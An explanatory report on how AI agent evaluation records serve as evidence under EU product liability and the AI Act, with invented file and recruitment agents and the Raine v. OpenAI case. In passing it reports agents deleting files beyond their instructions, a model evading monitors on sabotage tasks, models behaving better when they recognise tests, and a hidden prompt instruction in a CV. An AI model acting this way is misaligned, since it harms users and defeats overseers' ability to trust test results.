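# What evaluation records can prove in liability and regulatory disputes over AI agents

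## What is an evaluation record, and when does it become evidence?

An evaluation record is any document or data file that shows how people tested an AI agent, what they found and what they decided as a result. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software or in the world, with limited step-by-step human direction. Companies make most evaluation records for their own use, to find faults and decide whether a product is ready for release. A record becomes evidence when someone relies on it to prove a disputed fact. That may be a regulator investigating the company, a person suing over harm an agent caused, or the company itself, trying to show that it was careful.

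Lawyers define "agent" in slightly different ways. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) includes systems that a human partly supervises, because a workable liability regime has to deal with those as well as with fully autonomous ones. The EU AI Act covers agents under its general definition of an AI system. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, that definition includes machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority in professional work, so a family using an agent at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

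### The file agent and its accident

Agents that handle files on home computers are already on sale. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) describes Cowork, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that plans and carries out jobs such as renaming the files in a messy downloads folder, once the user gives it access to the folder. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, records an allegation made in February 2026 by the venture capitalist Nick Davidov. He said that he asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, and that it deleted a folder holding roughly 15 years of family photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* put the number of photographs at more than 15,000 and reported that the deletion bypassed the computer's Trash folder. Apple's support staff helped Davidov restore the files through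 iCloud. In a later report, *I broke something*, Fadilpašić (2026) described a coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

A hypothetical product of the same sort, the file agent, sorts and deletes files on home computers. A company sells it to consumers in the EU from early 2027. Before release, the company's testers run it 200 times on practice computers. In one run, the agent is told to clear out temporary files and also deletes a folder of pictures. The engineers rewrite the agent's standing instructions, and a manager approves the release. Some months later, the agent permanently deletes a family's photographs during an ordinary tidy-up, and the family has no backup.

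### The records, from test plan to outside review

The company's records begin with a test plan, which the testers write before running any tests. It lists the tasks, the number of runs and the results that will count as failures, so that nobody can change the pass mark after seeing the results. The AI Act defines one kind of test plan, the real-world testing plan, which covers the objectives, method, place, population, period and monitoring of a test in real-world conditions. The file agent's plan calls for 200 runs and counts any deletion beyond the user's instruction as a failure.

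During each run, the test software automatically records the inputs, the agent's actions, the outputs, the settings and the times in a test log. Engineers use the log to work out why a run went wrong. The settings can affect what a result shows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding agent that by default can edit files only inside the user's current workspace, although users can approve commands that run without that limit. If a test run with the limit on finds no problems, that is weak evidence of how the agent behaves when the limit is off.

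Testers then condense the logs into a test report, which gives managers the scores, the failures and the likely causes. A report may depart from the plan for innocent reasons. For example, OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public test of how well an AI system can exploit flaws in web applications, because it had trouble adapting the test to its own infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed this, but if a company doesn't, someone who has the report without the plan may never learn that anything is missing.

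A developer may also publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards to customers, researchers and the public. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, dated 5 February 2026, OpenAI warned that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. The company had observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. It therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also built a new test of whether the model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions.

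In a court case, a card like this mainly helps prove what the industry knew by a certain date. After February 2026, the maker of a file agent would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen data loss from a request to tidy up files. The card is much weaker as proof about another company's product. Even for OpenAI's own product, the training it describes concentrated on edits a user makes while the agent is working, so it is weaker evidence of how the agent would treat a folder of old photographs.

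The decision to release should be recorded in a signoff document, in which a named person accepts the test results and approves, limits or refuses the release on a stated date. According to OpenAI's card, the company's Safety Advisory Group and its leadership reviewed the hacking results of earlier models. A signoff document would add the reviewers' names, the date and the results they saw. If a product fails one of the company's own release rules, an authorized manager may grant an exception, also called a waiver, and record the reason and any conditions. For example, the file agent's maker has a rule against releasing a version that has destroyed a user's files in testing. The manager waives the rule because the instructions have been rewritten, on condition that the testers repeat the failed test within 30 days.

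After release, new records come from real use. A monitoring program generates a monitoring alert when an agent's behaviour matches a pattern of concern, so that staff can step in or investigate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), on its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that the company monitors all outside use in which the model operates tools, but that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. The absence of an alert is therefore poor proof that nothing went wrong. A runtime log is the record an agent makes automatically during real use. On the family's computer, it would list the deletion commands and their times, if the company designed the agent to keep one and nothing has overwritten it.

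An outside review is an assessment by people who do not work for the company, such as staff of a specialist testing firm or a government institute. It checks the company's own conclusions and can take place before release or after an accident. Regulators can also bring in reviewers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises certain AI systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

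### Burden and standard of proof

The party with the burden of proof has to prove a disputed fact, and loses on that point if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. English and American civil courts usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not, while German courts generally ask whether the judge is fully convinced. The same test log could therefore be enough to prove a fact in one country but not in another.

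The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It leaves the general standard of proof to national law but sets thresholds for particular steps. To obtain the company's evidence, the family needs facts that make its claim plausible. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume one once the family shows that it is likely. This presumption is rebuttable, which means the court takes the defect as proved unless the other side disproves it. The court must also presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence that the Directive requires it to disclose, so a missing test log can hurt the company more than an unfavorable one.

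In a regulatory case, the authority must prove the breach. Before the AI Office decides that a company has not complied, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine that follows. But where the law requires a provider to demonstrate compliance in advance, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, a gap in the records counts against the provider from the start.

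### One failed test, three legal questions

A dispute over an agent can raise three questions: whether the company broke a rule, whether the product was defective, and whether the company took due care. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, a law firm's analysis, assigns each to a different body of law. The AI Act is compliance legislation. The Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability, so the injured person need not show that anyone was at fault. National law still governs claims based on fault, which in many countries depend on what care a reasonable company would have taken.

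The answers can differ. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. A company may test carefully and still sell a defective product, or carelessly skip its tests and happen to sell one without a defect. The failed run of the file agent bears on the three questions as follows.

| Question | Who must prove it | What the failed test contributes |
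|---|---|---|
| Did the company break a rule? | The regulator | Little by itself, since the AI Act does not oblige the maker of an ordinary consumer agent to pass such a test. For a high-risk system, the failure would point to a risk that the provider had to deal with. |
| Was the product defective? | The injured person, sometimes with the help of a presumption | Some proof that the agent could destroy files it should have kept. Its weight depends on how closely the version and settings in the test match those on the family's computer. |
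| Did the company take due care? | The injured person, as a rule, under national law | Proof that the company knew of the danger before release. Much then depends on the rewritten instructions, the waiver and the repeat test. |

Bird & Bird note that French lawyers generally consider fault harder to prove than a defect, because the claimant has to show wrongdoing. Frank internal records could make fault easier to prove. A signoff document may show directly what a manager knew and chose to accept, whereas proving a defect may still require an expert to explain why the agent deleted the photographs.

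### Which EU rules apply, and from when

The file agent is probably not a high-risk system, for which the AI Act requires testing, documentation and a conformity assessment (the procedure for establishing that a system meets the Act's requirements). The law firm Cooley's list of the main areas for stand-alone high-risk systems includes employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure, but not tidying a home computer. The other high-risk systems are those that serve as safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Union explains in the Digital Omnibus that a system meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience has no safety function.

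The Act's safety component rule would not normally make file software for an ordinary home computer high-risk, even if the family argued that its photographs are property. The definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers property, but it leads to high-risk status only where the AI is part of a product that EU sectoral safety law covers and that an outside body must assess. The answer might change if the company marketed the same software to employers for filtering job applications, though the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk.

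So the file agent's maker was not required to compile technical documentation, the documents that support a conformity assessment, and a claimant cannot treat their absence as a breach of the AI Act. Any test records that exist are mostly ones the company chose to make. The Act also exempts most testing done before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. This exemption is relevant to the agents that left their test environments in July 2026.

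The main dates are these:

- 28 September 2022: the European Commission proposes an AI Liability Directive, with special rules for fault claims over harm from AI.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force, with its duties starting in stages.
- 6 October 2025: the Commission publishes its formal withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive.
- 27 July 2026: the Digital Omnibus enters into force and postpones the high-risk duties.
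- 9 December 2026: the new Product Liability Directive starts to cover products that companies place on the market or put into service from this day on.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than planned.
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk duties begin for systems embedded in regulated products, a year later than planned.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that first go on sale after 8 December 2026, so it covers a product that first goes on sale on the 9th. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Many commentaries give the original wording, "after 9 December 2026", which *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed. The new directive expressly treats software as a product and covers the destruction of data that people do not use for professional purposes, so both the file agent and the family's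 photographs fall within it.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and the national assessment bodies were late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a stand-alone system on the market before December 2027 comes under these duties only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. High-risk agents may therefore be used lawfully for some years without a conformity file.

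The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made fault claims easier to prove. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, describes a rebuttable presumption of causality and a power for courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission saw no prospect of agreement and would consider a revised proposal or another approach. The file agent's victims lose less from the withdrawal than it seems, because the disclosure power would have covered only high-risk systems, and the Product Liability Directive's own disclosure rule has no such limit.

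Scholars disagree about whether fault law needs special rules for AI. Many argue that ordinary ideas of causation don't work for AI systems because the systems are unpredictable. Herbosch replies that tort law needs only targeted refinements, since courts have long handled similar uncertainty in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared with proper treatment. Even if that is right, a claimant in the EU has to work with whatever refinements one country's courts have made. In France, the family would have to prove both a fault and that it caused the loss, though the judge may allow inferences from "serious, precise, and consistent" circumstances. Courts in other member states would apply different rules to the same test log.

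## What facts can a log or a test result establish?

Whichever country's rules apply, a court hearing the family's case has to find out what the file agent did on one particular afternoon, and the obvious evidence is the runtime log. The court may also want to know how often the agent does such things. Test results are the obvious evidence for that, but it is easy to infer more from both kinds of evidence than they establish.

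### What a log has to contain

Suppose the runtime log on the family's computer records that the agent deleted the folder "Pictures/2011" at 14:03:07 and that the operating system permitted it. If the log is genuine, it proves that the agent, rather than a member of the family, issued the command, and that no safeguard in the operating system blocked it. The entry is much less help with the questions a lawyer would ask next, such as whether anyone could have stopped the deletion and whether the agent should have been accessing that folder.

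*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a criterion for when a record can settle yes-or-no questions about specific events, the authority behind them and the connections between them. A record settles such a question if some procedure can derive the correct answer from the record's contents. Janssen argues that this is possible only if the record labels events by the category that matters in law, for example by marking a file as personal data and not just as a file. The record must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as who authorised an action, where information came from, or whether a permission was still in force.

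If two different sequences of events would leave exactly the same log, and the answer to a question is "yes" for one and "no" for the other, nobody can answer that question from the log alone.

Janssen works through four questions: whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a barrier kept data from moving between two parts of an organisation, whether a human was able to intervene, and whether delegated authority was valid when the agent used it. The last two would come up in the family's case.

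In Janssen's analysis, whether a human could intervene depends on whether someone had the authority to stop the action and enough time to do so. The log entry for 14:03:07 would be identical in two different histories. In one, the agent displays the message "Delete Pictures/2011?" for 30 seconds, with a cancel button, while the father sits at the desk. In the other, it deletes the folder immediately while its window is minimised. To distinguish them, the log would need to record that a prompt appeared, how long it stayed on the screen and whether the cancel button worked. In a workplace, it would also need to show that the person at the screen had the right to override the agent, since an employee may be able to watch an agent without being allowed to stop it.

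A log alone can sometimes nearly establish whether a person had a chance to stop an agent. If it shows 4,000 deletions in two seconds, a court could infer that nobody had time to react once the deletions began. But the court still wouldn't know whether the agent had first displayed the full list of planned deletions and asked for approval.

Delegated authority is permission to act on someone else's behalf. It is valid at a given moment only if someone has granted it, no one has revoked it, and the action falls within its scope and time limits. Suppose that on Monday the mother gives the agent access to all the family's folders to clear out temporary files. On Wednesday she withdraws its access to "Pictures". On Thursday the agent deletes "Pictures/2011" anyway, using a permission it stored on Monday. The log entry reads "permitted" because the software's check succeeded, and it would read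 the same if she had never withdrawn access. The entry does not link the deletion to the state of the permission at 14:03:07.

Establishing what the agent was permitted to do is a separate difficulty. Access to a folder lets an agent change any file in it, but the mother told the agent to remove only temporary files. If the log identified the deleted files as photographs and linked the deletion to her instruction, it would be strong evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority. If the log recorded only file paths, the two sides would be left to argue over whether the agent had done so.

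### Why a tamper-proof log can still fail

A company can protect its logs by attaching to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the one before it. If someone later alters an entry, the codes will no longer match, and the change will show. This gives the log integrity, which Janssen distinguishes from the ability to settle a legal question. The codes can show that nobody changed the word "permitted" after the event, but not what the mother had permitted.

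The protection also starts only when the software writes the entry. If the engineers never programmed the agent to record its prompts, the chain will preserve a log without prompts. It will also preserve the agent's mistakes, such as labeling the photographs as temporary files. Janssen accepts that even a log with the right labels and relations may be incomplete, selective or dishonest, so the criterion is only a minimum requirement. Some events are also missing from the log entirely. For example, the file agent might call a separate disk-cleaning program that deletes the pictures, and the agent's log would show the call but perhaps not the deletion.

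Janssen supports the criterion with argument but has no experimental results so far. In the planned experiment, three panels of specialists in fields such as data protection and audit would review the same cases. The first panel would see only events, times and permissions. The second would also see how the events were connected, and the third would see all of this plus the legal labels. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine from this record". Janssen says the criterion would be false or trivial if the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations. Janssen had not yet recruited the panels when the paper appeared in July 2026.

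It is also unclear how much the criterion would matter in court, even if the court admits the log. Janssen considers what a record can establish by itself, whereas a court can read the log alongside the agent's settings, its design documents and the testimony of the person at the desk. Civil courts also don't usually need certainty, so an entry that would only "raise a suspicion" on Janssen's account might be enough to decide the case when other evidence supports the same conclusion. The criterion is probably more useful as a checklist for engineers deciding what an agent should record and for lawyers deciding what else to ask for.

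Janssen also excludes robustness, fairness and other statistical properties, because they depend on a range of behaviour and not on any particular event. The file agent's reliability is one of these properties, so the court needs test results to assess it.

### What 600 clean runs can rule out

In the company's original tests, the file agent wrongly deleted a folder of pictures in one run out of 200. If the testers run the rewritten version 600 times without an unrecoverable deletion, the result limits how common the fault can be, but it doesn't prove that the company has fixed it.

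Let p be the chance that the agent makes an unrecoverable deletion during any one task. The chance that a single run is clean is then 1 − p, and the chance that 600 independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^600. If p were 1%, that chance would be about 0.2%, so 600 clean runs would be an extraordinary fluke. If p were 0.1%, the chance would be about 55%, and a clean result would be no surprise. To find a 95% upper bound, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean result would have a chance of exactly 5%:

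(1 − p)^600 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

600 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/600 = 0.5%

The exact figure is 0.498%. The shortcut, called the rule of three, puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n runs without a failure.

If 20,000 households each give the agent one task a week, it will carry out about a million tasks a year, and even a failure rate of 0.5% would mean about 5,000 unrecoverable deletions. The clean test result is compatible with that many deletions or with none. The table shows how slowly the bound falls as the company does more testing. Its first row uses the same method without the rule of three, a shortcut that works only when there are no failures.

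| Test result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Deletions per million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 200 runs | 2.35% | 23,500 |
| 0 failures in 200 runs | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 0 failures in 600 runs | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 0 failures in 3,000 runs | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0 failures in 3 million runs | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 600 new runs without a failure are weaker evidence than they look, and they do not prove that the new instructions worked. If rewriting the instructions had made no difference, and one failure was going to occur somewhere in the 800 runs, there would be a one in four chance of it occurring in the first 200, as it did.

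The family could also misread the result by treating 5,000 as an estimate of how many deletions will happen. The figure comes from the highest failure rate that the tests did not rule out. A claimant who has to prove that the agent is unsafe would need evidence of actual failures.

The "95%" describes the method, which produces a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 0.5%. To calculate a probability that a court could compare with "more likely than not", a statistician must first assume how plausible each failure rate was before the tests. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, then after 600 clean runs the true rate is as likely to be below about 0.115% (1,150 deletions per million tasks) as above it. An expert who started with a different assumption would get a different figure, so the two sides' experts could disagree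 without either making an arithmetic mistake.

### The assumptions behind the number

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the testers used 20 practice computers and ran the agent 30 times on each. If the deletions depend on how the folders are arranged (say, on whether someone has stored photographs in a folder called "temp"), then repeat runs on the same computer add little information. In the extreme case, the 600 runs are equivalent to only 20 tests, and the upper bound is about 14%. A reader could detect this problem from the test log, but not from a test report that gives only "600 runs, no failures".

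The tested version must also be the one on the family's computer, and a product's name doesn't reliably identify the version. In an October 2025 addendum to the system card for its GPT-5 model, OpenAI compared the versions of 15 August and 3 October. The score rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on the "mental health" tests and from 50.7% to 97.6% on the "emotional reliance" tests. A score for "GPT-5" is therefore of little use to a court without a date. OpenAI created both sets of tests after it launched the August version, and then ran them on that version. The low scores are evidence of how the August version behaved, but they don't show that the company knew about the behaviour at launch.

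Even a single version can get different scores. In the addendum, the August version scored 80.5% on requests for self-harm instructions. A month later, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1 listed what appears to be the same version at 85.8% in the same category. In its March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI cautioned that its tests are subject to some variation and that the scores of older models come from the latest versions of those models. Two different scores for one model therefore don't necessarily mean that anyone lied. To find the reason for the difference, a lawyer can check the test logs for the exact version and settings.

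Tools and settings matter for the same reason. If the testers' computers moved deleted files to the Trash and the family's computer erased them immediately, the 600 runs tested a safer setup. The testers may also have missed some failures. If their checking software detects only half of all unrecoverable deletions, the upper bound doubles to about 1%.

Finally, the test tasks have to resemble the tasks customers give the agent. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) similarly argues that lawyers who use AI to draft documents need evidence about a particular tool on a particular task, rather than about AI tools in general. A practice computer with a few hundred neatly named files is a poor substitute for one on which a family has kept everything for 15 years. No formula can correct for this difference, and more runs on the same practice computers will only lower the statistical bound.

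### Two scores for the same model

*Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over the chatbot ChatGPT, shows how much the choice of test can matter. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death. Although a chatbot that only writes replies is not an AI agent, testers of both face a similar problem, because behaviour over many steps may differ from behaviour in a single step.

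In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using, scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions but 73.5% in dialogues with several turns. They take these figures from the GPT-5 system card of 7 August 2025 and argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations. The complaint also makes other allegations, including about the speed of the release.

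OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), dated two days before the GPT-5 card, gives the same two scores for GPT-4o, along with scores for three other models. OpenAI's standard tests combine requests for self-harm instructions with statements of intent to self-harm, while its newer, harder tests score them separately.

| Model | Standard set: self-harm | Harder set: self-harm instructions | Harder set: self-harm intent |
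|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 91.0% | 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.9% | 89.3% |

Each of these scores measures how often the model avoided replies that breached OpenAI's safety policies, as judged by another AI model. A reply could pass this test without being a good response to a person in distress. The complaint describes the scores less precisely, as rates of success in "identifying" self-harm content.

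The four models score almost the same on the standard set. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its recent models had reached the top of the scale, so the set no longer usefully measured further progress. On the harder set, GPT-4o scores well below the others in the instructions category. The score of 100% was accurate, but it was very weak evidence of how the model would behave in a long and difficult conversation.

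The score of 73.5% does not mean that GPT-4o gave unsafe replies in a quarter of real conversations about self-harm. OpenAI designed the newer set to be more representative of real use, with many multi-turn conversations, but also more challenging, and it told readers to expect lower scores. In the GPT-5.4 card, it stated that error rates on the current version of these tests do not represent average traffic. The fall from 100% to 73.5% therefore combines the effects of longer and harder conversations. All four models scored lower on the newer set, which suggests that difficulty explains part of the fall. But GPT-4o fell by 26.5 points in the instructions category, compared with about 10 for o4-mini, so the newer tests also exposed a weakness in GPT-4o that the standard set had missed. To isolate the effect of length, testers would have to give the model the same request at the start of a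 conversation and again after many messages.

The complaint quotes some other evidence that conversation length matters. In a blog post of 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The family's lawyers call this an admission that the company already knew about the problem. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time", without giving a date, so the post alone doesn't show what the company knew when it released GPT-4o in May 2024.

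Scores from August 2025 don't show which tests OpenAI ran before releasing GPT-4o. The lawyers write only that the GPT-5 card "suggests" single-prompt testing. OpenAI says GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News report reposted by 1001rss. The best evidence would be the test plan and test logs from early 2024, which should show whether the testing included long conversations. No court has decided the matter. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

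### Models that can recognise a test

Another weakness of tests is that recent models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Testers have seen models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and have found that some models behave better when they write this. This can happen without anything like an intention to deceive, if the model's behaviour depends on details that are common in tests and rare elsewhere.

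Details of the file agent's practice computers might reveal that they are used for testing. Each has a dozen sample pictures, no browsing history and a user called "test". If the agent is more careful on such computers, the 600 clean runs measure only its careful behaviour. A test with 600,000 clean runs would lower the upper bound on its failure rate to 0.0005%, but only for computers of that kind.

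The company can address this by building more realistic practice computers, for example from copies of volunteers' disks. It can also compare runs in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down. After release, it can check the test results against runtime logs from customers who have agreed to share them. The words "this may be a test" in a test log give a claimant's expert good reason to doubt the clean result, but to prove that the agent behaves worse in people's homes, the expert would need evidence of its behaviour there or in more realistic tests.

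### From a failure rate to the cause of one accident

Even if the company knew the exact failure rate, it would not show that the agent destroyed this family's photographs. Photographs also disappear when a relative deletes them, a disk fails or a backup service makes an error.

Statistics can sometimes give the probability that an agent caused a particular loss. Suppose that in one year 400 of every million households with the file agent lose a folder of photographs, compared with 100 of every million households without it. If the two groups are alike in every other respect that matters, the agent accounts for about 300 of the 400 losses, so the chance that it was responsible for the loss in a household picked at random from the 400 is 75%. That may seem enough for a court that asks what is more likely than not, but whether the court would accept such an argument depends on national law.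 The figure is also the same for all 400 households, including the 100 or so that lost their photographs in some other way. The 600 test runs can't provide such a probability, because they contain no information about how often photographs vanish from computers without the agent.

With a good runtime log, the court can use facts about this household instead of the average failure rate. If the folder was on the disk when the agent started, and the log shows that the agent ran a command to delete it and that the command succeeded, the general failure rate hardly matters. The company cannot rebut that evidence by showing that such deletions happen in fewer than one task in 200. Likewise, a high failure rate would not help the family if the folder was already gone before the agent started.

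In a claim based on fault, the family must also show that something the company did wrong caused the loss. Suppose the company carelessly left out an automatic check that compares each deletion with the user's instruction. A log can't show whether the check would have saved the photographs, because the agent ran without it that afternoon. If an old copy of the disk exists without the photographs, engineers could restore it, fill the folder with substitutes and repeat the task with and without the check. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so the experiment would produce another pair of rates. For example, the agent might delete the folder in 40 out of 100 runs without the check and in 2 out of 100 with it. This would be much better evidence than the 600 general runs, since it uses the family's version, settings and folder structure, but it would still leave some doubt about what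 would have happened that afternoon with the check in place.

Williams describes a similar gap for AI-drafted legal documents, and argues that statistical methods do not apply to them because each document is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from a population. That claim is too broad, and Williams also calls for shared measures of error, which would help in choosing a tool. But Williams is right that an error rate can't show whether the document on a lawyer's desk is sound. Williams adds that a judgment about one output does not generalise. One proven deletion therefore shows that the file agent can destroy photographs, but not how often it does so.

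In *Raine*, the court will have an unusually full record of the events. The chat history shows what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine, which the 100% and 73.5% figures do not, and both sides rely on it. The complaint quotes replies that, the family alleges, encouraged him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said in a court filing that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that the company gave the transcripts to the court under seal. Both descriptions of the chats could be accurate, since thousands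 of messages can include both referrals to help and harmful replies. The transcripts cannot by themselves settle the harder question of whether he would have lived if the replies had been different.

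## What do the records prove in an EU AI Act conformity assessment?

In a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system uses test results to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements. This happens before the system goes on sale, whereas a court usually sees such results after something has gone wrong. For most stand-alone systems, the provider also decides whether the results demonstrate compliance.

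The file agent doesn't need a conformity assessment, so this section uses a second invented product, a recruitment agent that a software company sells to employers. The agent opens each application, searches the web for the projects the applicant mentions, emails applicants about missing documents and scores each applicant. It then sends a shortlist to a recruiter, who makes the final choice. The company built the agent on another developer's general-purpose model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar system without the emails and web searches, and points out that the Act lists tools for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates among its high-risk uses. The duties for these systems begin on 2 December 2027.

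A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might avoid those duties, because the Act exempts some systems in the listed fields that pose no significant risk. The provider must still write down its reasons for using the exemption before release, and the European Union expects authorities to be able to request them under the Digital Omnibus of July 2026. The recruitment agent can't use this exemption because it profiles people, and the Act always treats listed systems that do so as high-risk.

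### A pass mark set in advance

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's edition of the amended Act, requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, take measures against them, and revise the assessment and measures as evidence comes in from real use. It must also consider foreseeable misuse. For the recruitment agent, the risks might include rejecting good applicants because of an unusual CV layout, scoring women lower than equally qualified men, and obeying an instruction that an applicant has hidden in white text.

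The provider must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", a rule the Omnibus did not change. A metric is the quantity the testers measure, and a threshold is the value it must reach. The Act does not define "probabilistic", but a sensible threshold would specify how confident the testers must be in the result.

Suppose the company's test plan requires 95% confidence that the agent rejects no more than 2% of applicants who meet every stated requirement. The testers give it 1,000 such applications. If it wrongly rejects 12, the observed rate is 1.2% and the 95% upper bound is about 1.94%, so it passes. With 13 wrong rejections, the bound rises to about 2.06% and it fails. If the plan had only required an observed rate of no more than 2%, the agent could have passed with 20 wrong rejections. An assessor who has only the test report can't tell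 which rule the company started with, so they need a test plan dated before the first run.

The company set the 2% limit. The Act requires thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and measures that leave a remaining risk "judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgment or set a limit. If 100,000 qualified people apply through the agent each year, a 2% error rate means 2,000 wrongful rejections. A company could try to justify that number by comparing it with the errors of human recruiters, or with the cost of reducing it, but neither comparison puts a value on an applicant's right to equal treatment. The signed report proves that the agent met the company's limit in the test. An authority could accept every figure in the report and still argue that the limit was too high.

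### The file and the signed test report

The provider collects its evidence in the technical documentation. *Annex IV*, also in the European Commission's edition, lists the contents, including the system's purpose and version, the main design choices, the data used to train and test it, the arrangements for human oversight, the risk management system and the changes made to the AI system over its lifetime. It also calls for "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

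On the natural reading of "all", the provider must include reports of failed tests as well as successful ones, each dated and signed. A company might argue that the words cover only signed reports, which would let it keep a bad report out of the file by leaving it unsigned. That reading fits poorly with Article 11, which requires documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities the information they need in a clear and comprehensive form. No court has had to choose between the two readings, because the duty does not yet apply.

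The annex does not identify the "responsible persons" either, but the quality management system may help to identify them. Under Article 17, this is a set of written policies and procedures that covers, among other things, how the company tests its products, how it manages changes and which staff are accountable for what. If those procedures make the head of testing responsible for test reports, a report with only the sales director's signature should prompt questions. The procedures prove only what the staff were supposed to do, so the company needs the test logs to show that they did it.

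A signed test report also covers less than a signoff document, which records the decision to release the system, the options considered and the reasons for going ahead. The person who signs the recruitment agent's report vouches for its account of 1,000 test runs, but need not have approved the release. Annex IV does not expressly require a separate signoff document.

The amended Article 11 lets small and medium-sized enterprises, and now also slightly larger "small mid-caps", simplify the Annex IV information, using a form that the Commission is to provide. Outside assessors must accept that form. Article 17 likewise lets a company scale its quality management to its size, although it must keep the rigour needed for its AI system to comply. An authority therefore can't infer a breach just because a small company's file is shorter than a large company's.

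### Runtime logs and retention periods

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act specifies some minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, but none for recruitment.

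The company could therefore design a log that records only the application number, score, model version and time, and argue that this is enough. Such a log would show that the agent gave an applicant 41 points out of 100, but not which web pages it had read about her or whether it had found another person with the same name. Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, so an authority could reply that an agent that searches the web for information about people needs to record what it found.

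The records also have very different retention periods. The provider must keep the documentation for 10 years, as the consultancy ADVISORI notes in *Precise technical documentation for EU AI Act compliance*. Under Article 18, this period starts when the system goes on the market or into service, and it also applies to the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer, here the employer, to keep the runtime logs under their own control for only six months at minimum, unless other law provides otherwise.

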